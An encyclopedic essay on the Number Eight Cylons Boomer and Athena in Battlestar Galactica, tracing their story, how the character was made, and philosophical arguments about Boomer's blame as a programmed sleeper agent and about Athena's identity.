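# Sharon Valerii in Battlestar Galactica: Boomer, Athena and the Cylon Number Eight

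## The series, the Cylons and the two Sharons

Number Eight is a model of artificial person in *Battlestar Galactica*, an American science fiction television series that Ronald D. Moore and David Eick created for the Sci Fi Channel. The Canadian-American actor Grace Park plays every copy of the model. Two copies, both called Sharon, are major characters. Boomer is a pilot on the warship Galactica who believes she is human, although the Cylons, humanity's enemies, planted her there. Athena knows from the start that she is a Cylon. The Cylons send her to deceive a human officer, but she falls in love with him and defects. SF Encyclopedia's *Battlestar Galactica* lists a 240-minute miniseries, which aired in 2003, and 73 episodes from 2004 to 2009.

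Philosophers have used the two Sharons to ask whether Boomer is to blame for acts her makers programmed her to commit, and whether two women who look the same and share some memories are the same person. Other critics have asked what it means that an Asian actor plays Number Eight.

### The premise

Humans in the series live on twelve planets, the Twelve Colonies. Moore sets out their history in the *Series Bible* he wrote for the show's staff. The Colonies built the first Cylons as simple robots, put them to work in mines and later used them as soldiers. The machines grew more intelligent, became self-aware and rebelled. After ten years of war, the two sides signed an armistice and the Cylons left for a world of their own. For forty years they sent no one to the station where both sides had agreed to meet. During the war the Cylons had learned to break into computer networks, so the Colonies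 designed battlestars, large carriers for fighter craft whose computers are not networked. Galactica is one of these, and is so old that the fleet is about to turn her into a museum.

Then the Cylons return and destroy the Colonies in a surprise attack. Galactica escapes with a convoy of civilian ships and about 50,000 people. The series follows the survivors' search for Earth, a planet they know from their scriptures, with the Cylons pursuing them and Cylon agents on board.

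In an interview with Cullen (2002), *Ron Moore Provides Further Insights About His Take On Galactica*, Moore said that neither plain evil nor "programming" satisfied him as a reason for the victorious Cylons to chase a few refugees across the galaxy. He wanted something closer to the relation between parent and child. He explained the theology in a commentary on a third-season episode, which he recorded in front of a film class at Cornell University and which Battlestar Wiki transcribes in *Podcast:Torn*. The Cylons believe in one God, who made humans, found them wanting and had them build the Cylons as their replacement. On this view, children do not grow up until their parents are dead.

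### Copies, resurrection and sleeper agents

Some Cylons are still made of metal, like the Centurions that fight as infantry. Humanoid Cylons have living bodies and pass for human. There are twelve humanoid models, of which only seven know one another, according to a summary by NYU Journalism. The other five, the Final Five, have lived among humans without knowing they are Cylons. A model's number serves as its name, and the eight has no special meaning. Galactica Station's *Friday, July 28* (2006) preserves a blog post in which Moore told a fan that Number Six was a homage to the British series *The Prisoner* and that he had assigned the other numbers at random.

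Most models exist in many copies, which have the same body and tend toward the same temperament. *Sharon (disambiguation)*, an entry in the fan encyclopedia Battlestar Wiki, describes the Eights as more compassionate than other Cylons. Each copy still has its own mind, and in season 4 Boomer votes against every other Eight. In the series bible, Moore repeatedly warns the writers not to turn the Cylons into the Borg, the collective consciousness of *Star Trek*, because he wanted individuals with an unusual link to their kin. Memories can pass from one copy to another. Athena can impersonate Boomer because she has Boomer's memories at least up to the day of the attack, when Boomer flew away from the planet Caprica and left her crewmate Helo behind. Their histories differ after that day.

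When a humanoid Cylon dies, her memory and consciousness travel as data to an empty body of the same model, and she wakes up in it remembering her death. This process, called resurrection or downloading, works only within range of a resurrection ship or a similar facility. The Cylons can also "box" an individual by storing her consciousness without giving her a new body. Near the middle of season 4, humans and rebel Cylons destroy the Resurrection Hub, on which the system depends, and Cylons who die after that stay dead. Moore reasoned in the series bible that a society that devotes so many resources to this machinery must have "an almost pathological fear" of final death.

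The Cylons cannot have children. Moore told the Cornell students that this troubled the Cylons because they took procreation to be a commandment, and that all their laboratory attempts had failed. They theorized that the missing ingredient was love, so they staged a situation in which a human man, Helo, would fall in love with an Eight. Moore admitted to the class that biology does not work this way and that the show's supernatural side intrudes on its realism here. The experiment produces Hera, half human and half Cylon, whom both sides then want to control.

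Telling a humanoid Cylon from a human is difficult. The scientist Gaius Baltar invents a test that identifies Boomer as a Cylon, but he hides the result because he is afraid of her. A few differences show under unusual conditions. Athena can cut open her arm and connect herself to a ship's computer by optical cable, and she survives radiation that would kill a human pilot. Cylons can also "project", or see imagined surroundings in place of real ones, such as a forest instead of a corridor.

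A sleeper agent lives among the enemy until the time comes to act, and in this series she may not know she is an agent. Boomer's first memory, of crawling across artificial grass toward the family cat, Mr. Perkles, is false. Her parents and two younger brothers are also invented. They supposedly lived on Troy, a mining settlement where an explosion killed more than 200,000 people. The disaster left nobody who could contradict her, ruled out a background check and won her the sympathy of the military academy. In Moore's series bible, she boards the transport from Troy "fully aware of her mission and her nature", falls asleep, and wakes with her "cover program" running, believing she is Sharon Valerii, a human orphan. On Galactica she begins to lose stretches of time and to find traces of things she cannot remember doing.

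The scene on the transport would matter a good deal to anyone who wants to blame Boomer, because it shows an earlier self who knew the truth. But it comes from the series bible, a planning document that the episodes do not always follow. In the bible, for example, the Cylons model themselves on the human form, whereas the series later establishes that the Final Five created the other humanoid models. The bible also gives Boomer almost a year on Galactica before the attack, while Battlestar Wiki gives her two.

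### The people around them

- William Adama commands Galactica. He gave Boomer a second chance when she was a rookie who kept damaging the deck on landing.
- Laura Roslin was secretary of education before the attack and becomes president because everyone ahead of her in the line of succession is dead.
- Galen Tyrol, whom the crew call the Chief, runs the hangar deck and has a forbidden affair with Boomer. At the end of season 3 he learns that he is one of the Final Five.
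- Karl Agathon, call sign Helo, is Boomer's crewmate. He gives up his seat on the last flight off Caprica, and later marries Athena.
- Gaius Baltar takes that seat. He had let his lover into the Colonies' defence systems without knowing that she was a Cylon, and he spends years concealing it.
- Cally Henderson works on Tyrol's deck crew. She shoots Boomer dead, and afterwards marries Tyrol.
- Caprica Six is the copy of Number Six who seduced Baltar. She comes to think the destruction of humanity was wrong.
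- John Cavil is a Number One who despises the human side of his own nature. He leads the Cylons who still want to fight, and Boomer becomes his lover and ally.

### How the character was made

Both call signs come from the original *Battlestar Galactica* of 1978. In that series Lieutenant Boomer was a man, played by Herb Jefferson Jr., as Battlestar Wiki notes in its comparison of the two versions. Maren Jensen played Lieutenant Athena, Commander Adama's daughter.

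Moore also made Starbuck, the ace pilot, a woman, and this was the recasting that upset fans before the premiere. He told Cullen that the male rogue pilot had become a cliché, that women were moving closer to combat in the American forces, and that he wanted a military in which men and women served together, with all the friction that would bring. He did not mention Boomer. In Next TV's *The Hit That Zaps Sci-Fi Cliches*, he said he wanted a more equal balance of male and female roles, which presumably applies to her too but does not explain why he made her a Cylon.

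The Cylons were made to look human partly for budget reasons. According to Giant Freakin Robot's *Why The Battlestar Galactica Reboot Gave Us Humanoid Cylons*, Moore told a Comic-Con audience that the budget came first and the philosophy followed. Of the models he named to the Cornell class, the closest was the film *Blade Runner*, whose artificial people fear death and look for their maker. The timing also mattered. Eick recalled in /Film's *Reaching Daybreak* (2024) that he and Moore first discussed the project in February 2002 and bonded over the parallels between the old show's opening massacre and the attacks of 11 September. In his series bible, Moore asks what the fleet's "version of the Patriot Act" will be once people know that anyone might be a Cylon.

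Boomer's role was to make that fear immediate. The miniseries ends on a station the fleet has just left, where humanoid Cylons discuss the pursuit and one of them turns out to have Sharon's face. Viewers thus learn from another Eight that Boomer is a Cylon, while Boomer herself still doesn't know. Eick thought this ending was so chilling that it helped persuade the channel to order a series.

Park was also surprised to learn that Boomer was a Cylon. She first read for the part of Dualla, a communications officer, and then for Starbuck, where she was one of two finalists. The producers liked her enough to cast her as Boomer without an audition, so she read Boomer's scenes only after she had the job, according to Battlestar Wiki. At Space Con 2025, a fan convention in San Antonio, she said of the discovery, "I thought there was a mistake." Lapin-Bertone's *Grace Park was just as shocked as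 fans to learn Boomer was a Cylon*, which quotes the remark, also reports her saying that she felt bad for a while that the writers had made her character a Cylon.

The second Sharon was part of the plan almost from the start. Moore's *Battlestar Galactica Series Bible* (2003), dated 17 December, the month the miniseries aired, already has Helo meet a false Sharon on Caprica. Her job is to spy, and everything Helo tells her reaches the Cylons. By season 3 she had spent a long time in a cell. Moore said in the Cornell commentary that he put her back in uniform because he did not want her to become Hannibal Lecter, the captive killer whom investigators consult through the bars. He expected the trouble this would cause to be fun, and he kept some of the crew hostile to her.

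She gets her call sign in the same episode, "Torn". When another pilot calls her Boomer in the mess hall, Helo asks for better ideas. The crew offer "Chrome-dome" and "The Raptor Adaptor" before somebody suggests Athena. Until then, fans and the production team called the two characters "Galactica Sharon" and "Caprica Sharon".

### The two lives and the dates of the criticism

The table follows the biographies in Battlestar Wiki.

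| Season | Boomer | Athena |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2004–05) | Sabotages Galactica without knowing it, attempts suicide, shoots Adama | Poses as Boomer on Caprica, falls in love with Helo, becomes pregnant |
| 2 (2005–06) | Dies by Cally's shot, wakes among the Cylons, argues with Caprica Six for peace | Joins the fleet as a prisoner, helps to defend it, gives birth to Hera; Roslin hides the baby and has the parents told that she died |
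| 3 (2006–07) | Helps to lead the occupation of New Caprica, a human settlement; gives up on coexistence, threatens to kill Hera, dies and downloads again | Now married to Helo, becomes an officer, learns that Hera is alive and brings her back from the Cylons |
| 4 (2008–09) | Sides with Cavil, abducts Hera, returns her, dies for good by Athena's shot | Kills the leader of the rebel Cylons, loses Hera and recovers her, settles on a new Earth |

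The broadcast dates matter when reading the critics. British viewers saw Boomer shoot Adama on 24 January 2005 and Americans on 1 April, according to Battlestar Wiki's *Kobol's Last Gleaming, Part II*. Season 3 was over by 1 June 2007, when Moore explained in a conference call why he and Eick were ending the show, according to Los Angeles Times' *'Battlestar Galactica' producers* (2007). That October, Los Angeles Times' *'Battlestar Galactica' news* (2007) reported that the last twenty episodes would begin in early April. The finale aired on 20 March 2009.

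The philosophers George Dunn and Amy Kind published essays on the character in 2008 that cover the story only to the end of season 3. By then, Boomer has turned against humans and threatened a child, but she has not yet joined Cavil, kidnapped the child or given her back. Athena has been an officer for less than a season. Season 4 can therefore test Dunn and Kind's claims about both women, though imperfectly, because the show's writers were not following a finished plan. Jane Espenson, who joined the writers for that season, told /Film that scripts could depart from the outline and that a writer could kill a character if the story called for it.

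Juliana Hu Pegues's article on race and empire in the series also dates from 2008. Eve Bennett, who wrote about its Orientalism in 2012, had all four seasons to work from. She could also have seen *The Plan*, a 2009 television film that, as Moore described it in the Los Angeles Times' *'Battlestar Galactica' finale* (2009), retells the first two years from the Cylons' side. In the film, Cavil uses a statue of an elephant to bring out Boomer's Cylon programming, a detail that no one writing in 2008 could have considered.

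## Is Boomer responsible for what she was programmed to do?

Before her first death, Boomer harms people she loves without knowing she is doing it. Afterwards she knows what she is, and some of what she does is worse. The philosophical puzzle about her guilt comes mostly from the earlier period, but a good answer also has to make sense of her later actions.

### The sleeper

In "Water", early in season 1, Boomer finds herself soaking wet and cannot remember why. Some detonators are missing. While she and Tyrol work out what to do, explosives rupture the ship's tanks and 60 percent of Galactica's water escapes into space. Boomer then helps find the fleet a new supply. Faced with the evidence against her, she insists she would never do such a thing.

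Evidence that Boomer is a Cylon keeps growing. A Cylon suicide bomber nearly kills Adama, and Tyrol suspects that Boomer left a hatch open for the bomber. He ends their affair. She feels a strange attachment to a captured Raider, a living Cylon fighter craft, and finds the word "Cylon" on her locker mirror. In "Flesh and Bone" she takes Baltar's test and is briefly relieved because he hides the result.

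In "Kobol's Last Gleaming", Boomer tells Baltar that she has dark thoughts, that she is afraid of hurting someone and that somebody has to stop her. He replies that there are worse things than death, and leaves. She shoots herself, but the bullet only goes through her cheek. According to Battlestar Wiki, she survived because her Cylon side interfered with the attempt.

Adama, who knows none of this, sends her to destroy a Cylon basestar, a large carrier ship, with a nuclear warhead. The warhead will not release, so she climbs out and meets about a dozen copies of herself. She tells them she is Sharon Valerii, born on Troy, and they answer that she can't fight destiny. She completes the mission and flies home, where she shoots Adama twice in the chest while he is congratulating her.

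Boomer is hard to blame for sabotaging the water tanks, because she did not know what she was doing. She did come to suspect herself, though, and an officer who thinks she may be an enemy weapon ought to report it. Boomer went only partway, taking Baltar's Cylon test and later telling him that she was dangerous. Baltar knew the test had identified her as a Cylon but kept the result to himself, so he bears much of the blame for her shooting Adama. The strongest charge against Boomer is that she returned to Galactica and walked into the command centre with a gun after the other Eights on the basestar had shown her what she was.

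In the brig, Boomer asks Adama's deputy, Saul Tigh, to shoot her. Baltar poisons Tyrol, who is sharing her cell, and withholds the antidote until she tells him how many Cylons are in the fleet. She protests that she does not know, then says eight. She may have recovered a hidden memory, or she might have said any number to save Tyrol. As guards move her to a stronger cell, the crew heckle her in the corridor, and Cally steps forward and shoots her. Boomer's last words are that she loves Tyrol. Adama gives Cally thirty days for firing a weapon without authorization. Nobody tries Cally for murder, because the Colonials do not regard a Cylon as a person.

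In "Downloaded", Boomer wakes among the Cylons, who celebrate her as a hero. She refuses to be called an Eight and moves back into her old apartment on Caprica. D'Anna, a Number Three, wants to box her, but Boomer and Caprica Six campaign for peace and persuade a majority of Cylons that the slaughter of humanity was a mistake. This leads to the occupation of New Caprica, which Boomer helps to lead and which soon becomes a police state. She tries and fails to get Cally, who had killed her, off a list of prisoners due to be executed.

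When the occupation collapses, Boomer gives up on living with humans. The Cylons put her in charge of Hera, who does not take to her. In "Rapture", when Athena comes for the child, Boomer says she is done with that part of her life and threatens to break Hera's neck. Caprica Six stops her by breaking her neck, and Boomer downloads again.

### How Cavil calls up her other side

*The Plan* (2009) makes it difficult to suppose, as viewers could before, that Boomer planted the explosives and shot Adama as a kind of automaton. According to Battlestar Wiki's article on the film, Cavil, who is posing as a priest on Galactica, leaves a small elephant statue for her to find in the duty locker. When she sees it, she remembers that she is a Cylon. She goes to Cavil and proposes the attack on the water supply herself. He agrees and suggests that she die in the explosion. She argues that her cover is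 too good to waste, and mentions Tyrol. Cavil laughs at her choice of lover and tells her to kill herself anyway.

Boomer comes back wet, with the charges in place, and admits she is reluctant to destroy the fleet. Cavil scolds her and uses the statue to turn her back into the woman who thinks she is human. In a later meeting, with her Cylon memories active again, she suspects that she wrote "Cylon" on the mirror herself as a warning. After the shooting, Cavil visits her in the brig and reproaches her for leaving Adama alive. She says at first that she is not fully in control of herself, then admits she is drawn to her human life. He makes her believe she is human again and leaves her in the brig.

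Battlestar Wiki goes too far in concluding that Boomer acted of her own free will, although her human persona was unaware of it. Her hidden side is conscious and can plan, hesitate and argue, so she is not an automaton. But another person decides when she can access her own memories, and takes that access away when she starts to object.

The guides also disagree about the shooting. Battlestar Galactica Wiki, a separate fan encyclopedia, states that Boomer botched it on purpose. The other guide reports only that a drunken Six jokes to Cavil that Boomer shot badly because she loved Adama, and that Boomer confesses her reluctance to an angry superior. Boomer shot Adama twice in the chest, which could easily have killed him, so it is doubtful that she meant to spare him. The original performance can't settle the question. In io9's *BSG TV Movie Will Explain Boomer’s Steamy Fling With Cavil*,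 Park said that she had made up her own explanations for this part of Boomer's life and was having to revise them for the film.

*The Plan* also strengthens the case against Boomer in one respect, with a flashback to her conversation on a plane with Gina Inviere, a Number Six, just before Boomer becomes a sleeper agent. Moore's series bible had a similar scene. Philosophers distinguish direct responsibility for an act from derivative responsibility, which a person has because of something she did earlier. A man who gets drunk knowing he will drive is responsible for the crash even if he was by then too drunk to control the car. If Boomer freely agreed to forget who she was, she might have some derivative responsibility for the shooting. But her makers had prepared her for the mission, and it is doubtful how free she was to refuse it.

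### Dunn on being Boomer

George Dunn's chapter "Being Boomer", in Jason Eberl's Blackwell collection *Battlestar Galactica and Philosophy* (2008), begins with Baltar's Cylon test. Baltar explains that green means a normal human being and red means an evil Cylon. Dunn replies that a test can establish that Boomer is a Cylon, just as anyone can see that she has brown eyes. But it can't establish that she is evil, because that word carries a judgment about how to live, which she has to make from her own point of view. In "Downloaded", she has accepted that she is a Cylon, but she contemptuously calls herself a lying machine. Dunn borrows Nietzsche's remark that whoever despises himself still respects himself as the one who despises, since Boomer sides with humanity when she condemns the Cylon in herself.

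Dunn then distinguishes two senses in which a life can have a purpose. Boomer has ends that she embraces, such as serving Galactica and deserving her shipmates' love. She also has the purpose for which the Cylons made her, which she finds abhorrent. On Dunn's account, an end is hers if she endorses it, even if she never chose it at a particular moment. Her crisis comes from the conflict between the ends she endorses and the purpose the Cylons gave her.

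One way to clear Boomer of responsibility is the view of the Manichaeans, an ancient sect who held that good and evil fight over every human being. The soul belongs to the good, while an evil power made the body and its passions, so a person who does wrong is evil's victim. Most people who explained a lost temper this way would be flattering themselves, but the view comes close to describing Boomer, since a hostile power did build her body and give it orders. Her suicide attempt is also good evidence that she sided with the crew, because she was ready to die to protect them. Dunn objects that Boomer would have to disown a whole range of her own thoughts and acts as alien. *The Plan* makes this even harder, because the side she would have to disown is fond of the same people.

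Dunn takes a second reading from Socrates, who held that nobody does wrong knowingly and that wrongdoers are mistaken about what is good for them. On this reading, Boomer is a Cylon who has not understood her true good. D'Anna says much the same when she calls Boomer "a broken machine who thinks she's human". The argument is better than it sounds, because the Colonies did enslave the Cylons, and Adama comes to believe that he helped to provoke the attack. Boomer's certainty that humans are the good side also began with a false childhood, which is a poor basis for a moral belief. Yet after she learns the truth about herself, she still thinks the massacre was wrong and persuades other Cylons to agree, so any ignorance in "Downloaded" belonged to the majority who had still to be persuaded.

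Dunn does not think the facts can settle which diagnosis is right. He compares Boomer to the drawing that can be seen as an old woman or a young one, and borrows the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's term "parallax gap" for two views that cannot be combined. Drawing on Kant, he argues that Boomer still has autonomy, the capacity to choose which ends to endorse. She needs some standard to choose by, and both her communities offer one, but Dunn argues that autonomy is itself the standard. She should not hand her life over to an outside authority, human or Cylon, and she should protect the same capacity in others.

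By that measure, Boomer fails in "Rapture". Dunn reads New Caprica as her attempt to escape the choice by merging the two peoples. When the attempt fails, she tells herself that humans and Cylons were never meant to be together, and in Dunn's view she gives in to a destiny because she is tired of fighting it. He interprets her rage at Hera, who is both human and Cylon, as rage at what she has disowned in herself.

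Dunn's argument is persuasive about Boomer's identity but less complete about her guilt. She can use Kant's principle to decide what to do next. On whether she is to blame for shooting Adama, Dunn says only that she may find some consolation in knowing, "or at least believing", that she was not the real agent. He also treats her rather gently over New Caprica, since she knew who she was by then and held a position of authority. Her good intentions and shrinking influence lessen her share of the blame for the occupation but do not remove it.

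### If her loyalty was planted too

A harder problem for Dunn comes from his own claim, near the start of the chapter, that Boomer's attachment to the crew is itself a result of Cylon programming, designed to make her disguise more convincing. If so, when she endorses the human cause and rejects her Cylon orders, she may simply be following one piece of programming over another. It is then unclear why the endorsement should count as her own.

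Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known defence of the idea that someone can be responsible for acting on implanted desires. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr 2018) explains that Frankfurt distinguished desires to do things from desires about those desires. A person may want both to rest and to exercise, and also want to act on the desire to exercise. In Frankfurt's view, she acts freely when she is moved by the desire she wants to be moved by, however she came to have these desires. He accepted that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, she is responsible for what she does because of it.

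Frankfurt's account is kinder to Boomer than it sounds. The last thing the Boomer who thinks she is human wants is to act on her dark thoughts, so on this account she did not shoot Adama freely. Her devotion to the crew was free, wherever it came from. The hidden Boomer is harder to judge. She chose the water tanks as a target, which counts against her. But she was reluctant, and according to Battlestar Wiki's biography she mentally turned herself into a Centurion in order to shoot Adama, which suggests she was hardly wholehearted.

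Alfred Mele's cases are meant to show that a person's history does matter to moral responsibility. De Marco and Cyr retell one of them in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024). Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant those of Chuck, a killer who worked to become cruel. She wakes wanting to kill her neighbour, finds that the wish fits her new values, and kills him. She satisfies Frankfurt's conditions for responsibility, yet many people would not blame her as they blame Chuck.

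Sally keeps her memories but loses her values, while Boomer gets a false past and never, in her waking life, approves of the crime. So if Sally is innocent, Boomer surely is too. Mele's reverse case is more troubling for Boomer. Suppose the psychologists give Chuck Sally's values, and he spends the next day doing good. Many people would deny him credit for it. By the same reasoning, Boomer would deserve no credit for finding the water or destroying the basestar, and her love for Tyrol would belong to her makers.

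Derk Pereboom extends the doubt to everyone, using four cases. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes a Professor Plum reason selfishly, so he decides to kill someone. In the second they program Plum in advance, in the third a selfish society shapes him, and in the fourth he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom finds no difference relevant to responsibility between one case and the next, so if Plum is innocent in the first, he is innocent in the last. In the *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, Pereboom denies that anyone has the kind of free will at issue. On this view Boomer is not responsible, but neither are Cavil and Cally, so it doesn't help anyone who thinks her case is special.

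The philosopher Michael McKenna reverses the argument. He holds that an open-minded person should start with the ordinary man, admit being unsure whether he is responsible, and then apply the same uncertainty to the man with the button in his brain. Cyr goes further and defends Frankfurt, arguing that nobody chooses the character she starts with, so anyone who is ever free must at first be free while acting from a character that other people and circumstances gave her. On this view, manipulation of this kind reduces freedom but does not eliminate it, and freedom can then grow as a person examines what she was given, keeps some of it and rejects the rest.

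Cyr's reply seems the most useful one for Boomer, because it takes time into account. The Cylons gave her a false childhood and a readiness to love the people around her. They do not seem to have chosen Tyrol for her, or Cavil would not have been so amused, and they did not arrange Adama's patience with a bad pilot. Her loyalty came from two years of living with these people as well as from her programming. By "Downloaded" it is arguably her own, because she kept it after she had learned about the programming and had every reason to drop it.

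None of this makes Boomer guilty of the sabotage. In most manipulation cases, the victim knows what she is doing, and the dispute is about whether she is free. The waking Boomer did not know, which excuses her whether or not she was free. Cavil's statue also bypassed whatever judgment she had. Her original design is a weaker excuse, because every Eight could use it.

### Persons and what they answer for

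In another chapter of the Blackwell book, Robert Arp and Tracie Mahaffey argue that Cylons must answer for their crimes, including the murder of billions, because they are persons. They set five conditions for being a person: reason, mental states such as beliefs and emotions, language, relationships with other persons, and moral responsibility as a free being who could have done otherwise. They find plenty of evidence for the first four. Cavil reasons about executions on New Caprica, a tortured Six begs for death, and Athena marries and raises a child.

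The step to the fifth condition is too quick. A creature could reason, suffer and marry and still lack the freedom in question, and Arp and Mahaffey expressly leave aside whether Athena has free will. They also treat the Cylons as a group with one plan. Even if every Cylon is a person, and so can be answerable for some acts, that would not make Boomer answerable for an act she did not know she was committing, any more than being human makes a sleepwalker guilty. Arp and Mahaffey also observe that Cylons can tell their own memories from downloaded ones, but their example is Athena, and Boomer could not tell that her childhood was false.

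Their argument affects how we should judge Cally. If Boomer is a person, then Cally murdered a prisoner, and thirty days is a disgraceful sentence. The crew was inconsistent, since they treated Boomer as a person when they condemned her as a traitor but as a machine when she was killed.

### The later crimes

Nobody uses a statue on Boomer after her first download, so season 4 is the better test of Dunn's account. In "Six of One" the Raiders refuse to attack the human fleet because some of the Final Five are aboard, and Cavil wants to lobotomize them. The models split three to three until Boomer breaks the tie in his favour, saying that the Cylons need to be able to defend themselves. Civil war follows. A Raider is closer to an animal than a person, but she is still voting to remove a creature's ability to refuse an order, which is close to what the Cylons did to her. The vote is strongly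 at odds with Dunn's principle, even though voting against her own model looks like independence.

Natalie, the Six who leads the rebels, accuses Cavil of influencing Boomer. Boomer is his lover by then, and *The Plan* shows them kissing years earlier, during one of the meetings at which he reminded her why humanity had to die. Park told io9 that Boomer is drawn back to him without fully understanding why, so the old manipulation may still affect her. Still, Boomer can question Cavil, and she does when he attacks the rebels, but she stays with him.

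Boomer appears to rescue Ellen Tigh, Saul's wife and one of the Final Five, whose brain Cavil was about to have dissected, and returns with her to Galactica. Battlestar Wiki's biography of Boomer says she comes round to Ellen's views but also calls the escape engineered, and doesn't quite reconcile the two. The wiki's episode guide, *Someone to Watch Over Me*, is clearer, saying that Ellen later concludes Cavil let them go so that Boomer could get close to Hera.

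The rebel Cylons want to try Boomer for treason, and she may face execution. She shares with Tyrol a projection of the house they once planned to build, where they have a daughter. He knocks out another Eight, leaves her in Boomer's cell and frees Boomer. A reviewer for the Los Angeles Times (2009) admitted half believing that Boomer had reformed.

Boomer then beats Athena savagely and leaves her bound and gagged in a toilet stall. Helo comes in and mistakes Boomer for his wife. Boomer tries to put him off, then has sex with him. He has not consented, since he does not know who she is. Boomer may not realize that Athena has woken and can see them, but she glances towards the stall first, and according to Battlestar Wiki the writers meant the act as revenge on the woman who had taken over her life. She drugs Hera, hides her in a supply case and flies off, tearing a hole in Galactica as she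 jumps away.

These acts are freer than the shooting of Adama, and she is more to blame for them. She knows who she is and whom she is hurting, no one has taken away her memory, and she could warn people on both sides. David Weddle, who co-wrote the episode, thought that her false memories, her activation as a Cylon, the shooting of Adama, her own shooting by Cally and her experiences on New Caprica had left her "severely disturbed", and that she had misgivings before boarding the ship but felt she had gone too far to turn back. Park was stricter, and said that Boomer could have been a number of things but made a lot of poor decisions. The two views are largely compatible. Some philosophers hold that manipulation lessens blame by making it harder to do the right thing, and that seems true of Boomer here, although she can still do the right thing, as she soon shows.

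On the way to Cavil, Boomer cannot bring herself to sedate the crying Hera a second time. She shows her the imaginary house instead, and finds that Hera can enter it. Boomer still hands her over, and weeps when the girl calls out for her. This is difficult for the Socratic reading, because Boomer appears to know that she is doing wrong while she does it.

In the finale, Galactica attacks the Cylon base where a Number Four is experimenting on Hera. Boomer breaks his neck and carries the child back to her parents. Athena tells her that this does not make up for what she did, and Boomer says she knows. She asks them to tell Adama that she "owed him one". Battlestar Wiki's *Daybreak, Part II* describes the flashback that explains this, in which Adama gives the young Boomer another chance despite her bad landings, and she promises to repay him when it really means something. Athena then shoots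 Boomer, who does not resist.

Moore wrote this debt into the last episode, so it isn't evidence of what anyone planned for her in season 1. It does fit Dunn's idea that people make ends their own by endorsing them. The Cylons invented her childhood, but Adama did give her that second chance, and nobody ordered her to repay it. However, anyone who credits Boomer for bringing Hera back must also hold her responsible for taking Hera, since she knew what she was doing both times.

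## Is Athena a different person, and can she be trusted?

Soon after Boomer shoots Adama, Athena, another Number Eight, boards a ship of the fleet. Adama's son Lee, a pilot with the call sign Apollo, puts a gun to her head. When she later tells him that she did not shoot his father, he answers, "You're all the same."

Apollo could mean two different things. Kind points out in *I'm Sharon, But I'm A Different Sharon* that identical twins have the same qualities but are two people. The secret source who helps the resistance on New Caprica and the tactical officer on Galactica are one person, Felix Gaeta. If Apollo thinks Athena is the person who shot Adama, he is mistaken. But he may only mean that the Cylons built her to the same design as Boomer and could have given her the same orders. She could then be as dangerous as Boomer even if she is a different person.

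The fleet's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse Athena with Boomer. Greven's *Surprised by Cylons* quotes the critic Brian Ott, who argues that words like "toaster" and "skin job" encourage people to see all Cylons as a single faceless enemy. That is a fair criticism of the crew, but even if they used politer language, Adama still wouldn't know whether Athena has hidden orders.

### From Caprica to a cell on Galactica

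Athena's first job is to make Helo love her. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Sharon Agathon*, she pretends to rescue him from a Six and some Centurions, then takes him to a well-stocked fallout shelter where they could live for a long time. He keeps looking for a way off the planet. The Cylons then let him think they have captured her, and they plan to kill him if he does not try to save her. He tries, and soon afterwards they have sex in a forest. He believes she is Boomer, so he has not consented, and the same is true when Boomer deceives him in season 4.

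Her next orders are to keep Helo in a cabin in the woods and to kill him if he tries to leave. By now she loves him, and she takes him to the city of Delphi to steal a ship. When he sees another Eight there and runs away, she follows him and dares him to shoot her. He wounds her but can't bring himself to kill her. She tells him she is pregnant and that her love is real. Later she helps rescue Starbuck from a Cylon hospital, and the three of them fly to the fleet in a Cylon craft Athena has stolen.

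Roslin at first orders Athena thrown out of an airlock. She relents when Athena says she can find an ancient tomb on the planet Kobol, where Roslin hopes to learn the way to Earth. Roslin doesn't trust her, but reasons that Athena will cooperate to protect Helo and the child.

### The pilot both women remember

Kind's puzzle arises because Athena remembers parts of Boomer's life. John Locke held that a person's identity reaches as far back as her memory does. Kind explains that the relevant memories are of experiences from the inside, such as Tigh's memory of losing an eye, not of facts or skills. Under the main rival theory, a person lasts as long as her body, or at least her brain.

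The bodily theory does not fit the Cylons. One Number Three repeatedly kills herself, certain that she will wake up. Starbuck kills a Number Two called Leoben five times on New Caprica, and he tells her he will see her soon. Their confidence doesn't prove they survive, since a replica with the same memories would be just as confident. But the series treats the Cylon who wakes up as the one who died, and Kind reasonably concludes that Cylon identity must be psychological.

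Athena is a problem for Locke's theory. She remembers earning Boomer's pilot's wings and arriving on Galactica, and she greets Tyrol by saying that they haven't met but she remembers him. Boomer remembers the same events, so on Locke's theory Boomer and Athena are each the same person as the young pilot who earned the wings. Identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), so Boomer and Athena should be one person. Yet they are plainly two, with different aims and no access to each other's thoughts.

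Kind takes her solution from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If the Cylons downloaded Caprica Six into two bodies at once, she could not be identical to both resulting women, because they would not be identical to each other. But each would have everything that an ordinary resurrection preserves, and it would be odd to call this death when a single success would count as survival. As Parfit puts it, "Two does not equal zero." He concludes that what matters in survival is not identity but psychological continuity, which comes in degrees. Kind infers that even if Boomer died permanently, she would survive to some degree for as long as Athena did.

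Parfit's example may not fit Athena. The two women in it are created by dividing one life, whereas Athena seems to have already been someone when she took on Boomer's memories for her mission. Philosophers use the term "quasi-memory" for a state that feels like remembering an experience but leaves open whose experience it was. Athena treats Boomer's memories this way, since she agrees with Helo that it was the other Sharon who served in the fleet. If they are quasi-memories, the contradiction disappears, because Athena can remember the day Boomer got her wings without being the woman who got them. Kind suggests in a note that a double download might explain the shared memories, in which case Parfit's solution would still be needed.

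The series is inconsistent about how many of Boomer's memories Athena shares. Athena doesn't remember Boomer shooting Adama, and at first she doesn't know that Boomer is dead. Yet when Adama tries to strangle her on Kobol, she whispers, "And you ask why?", apparently answering a question he asked Boomer's corpse. Kind finds this mysterious. Battlestar Wiki's *Home, Part II* suggests that the line may be an editing error or a reference to a speech in the miniseries, in which Adama said that humanity had never asked why it deserved to survive.

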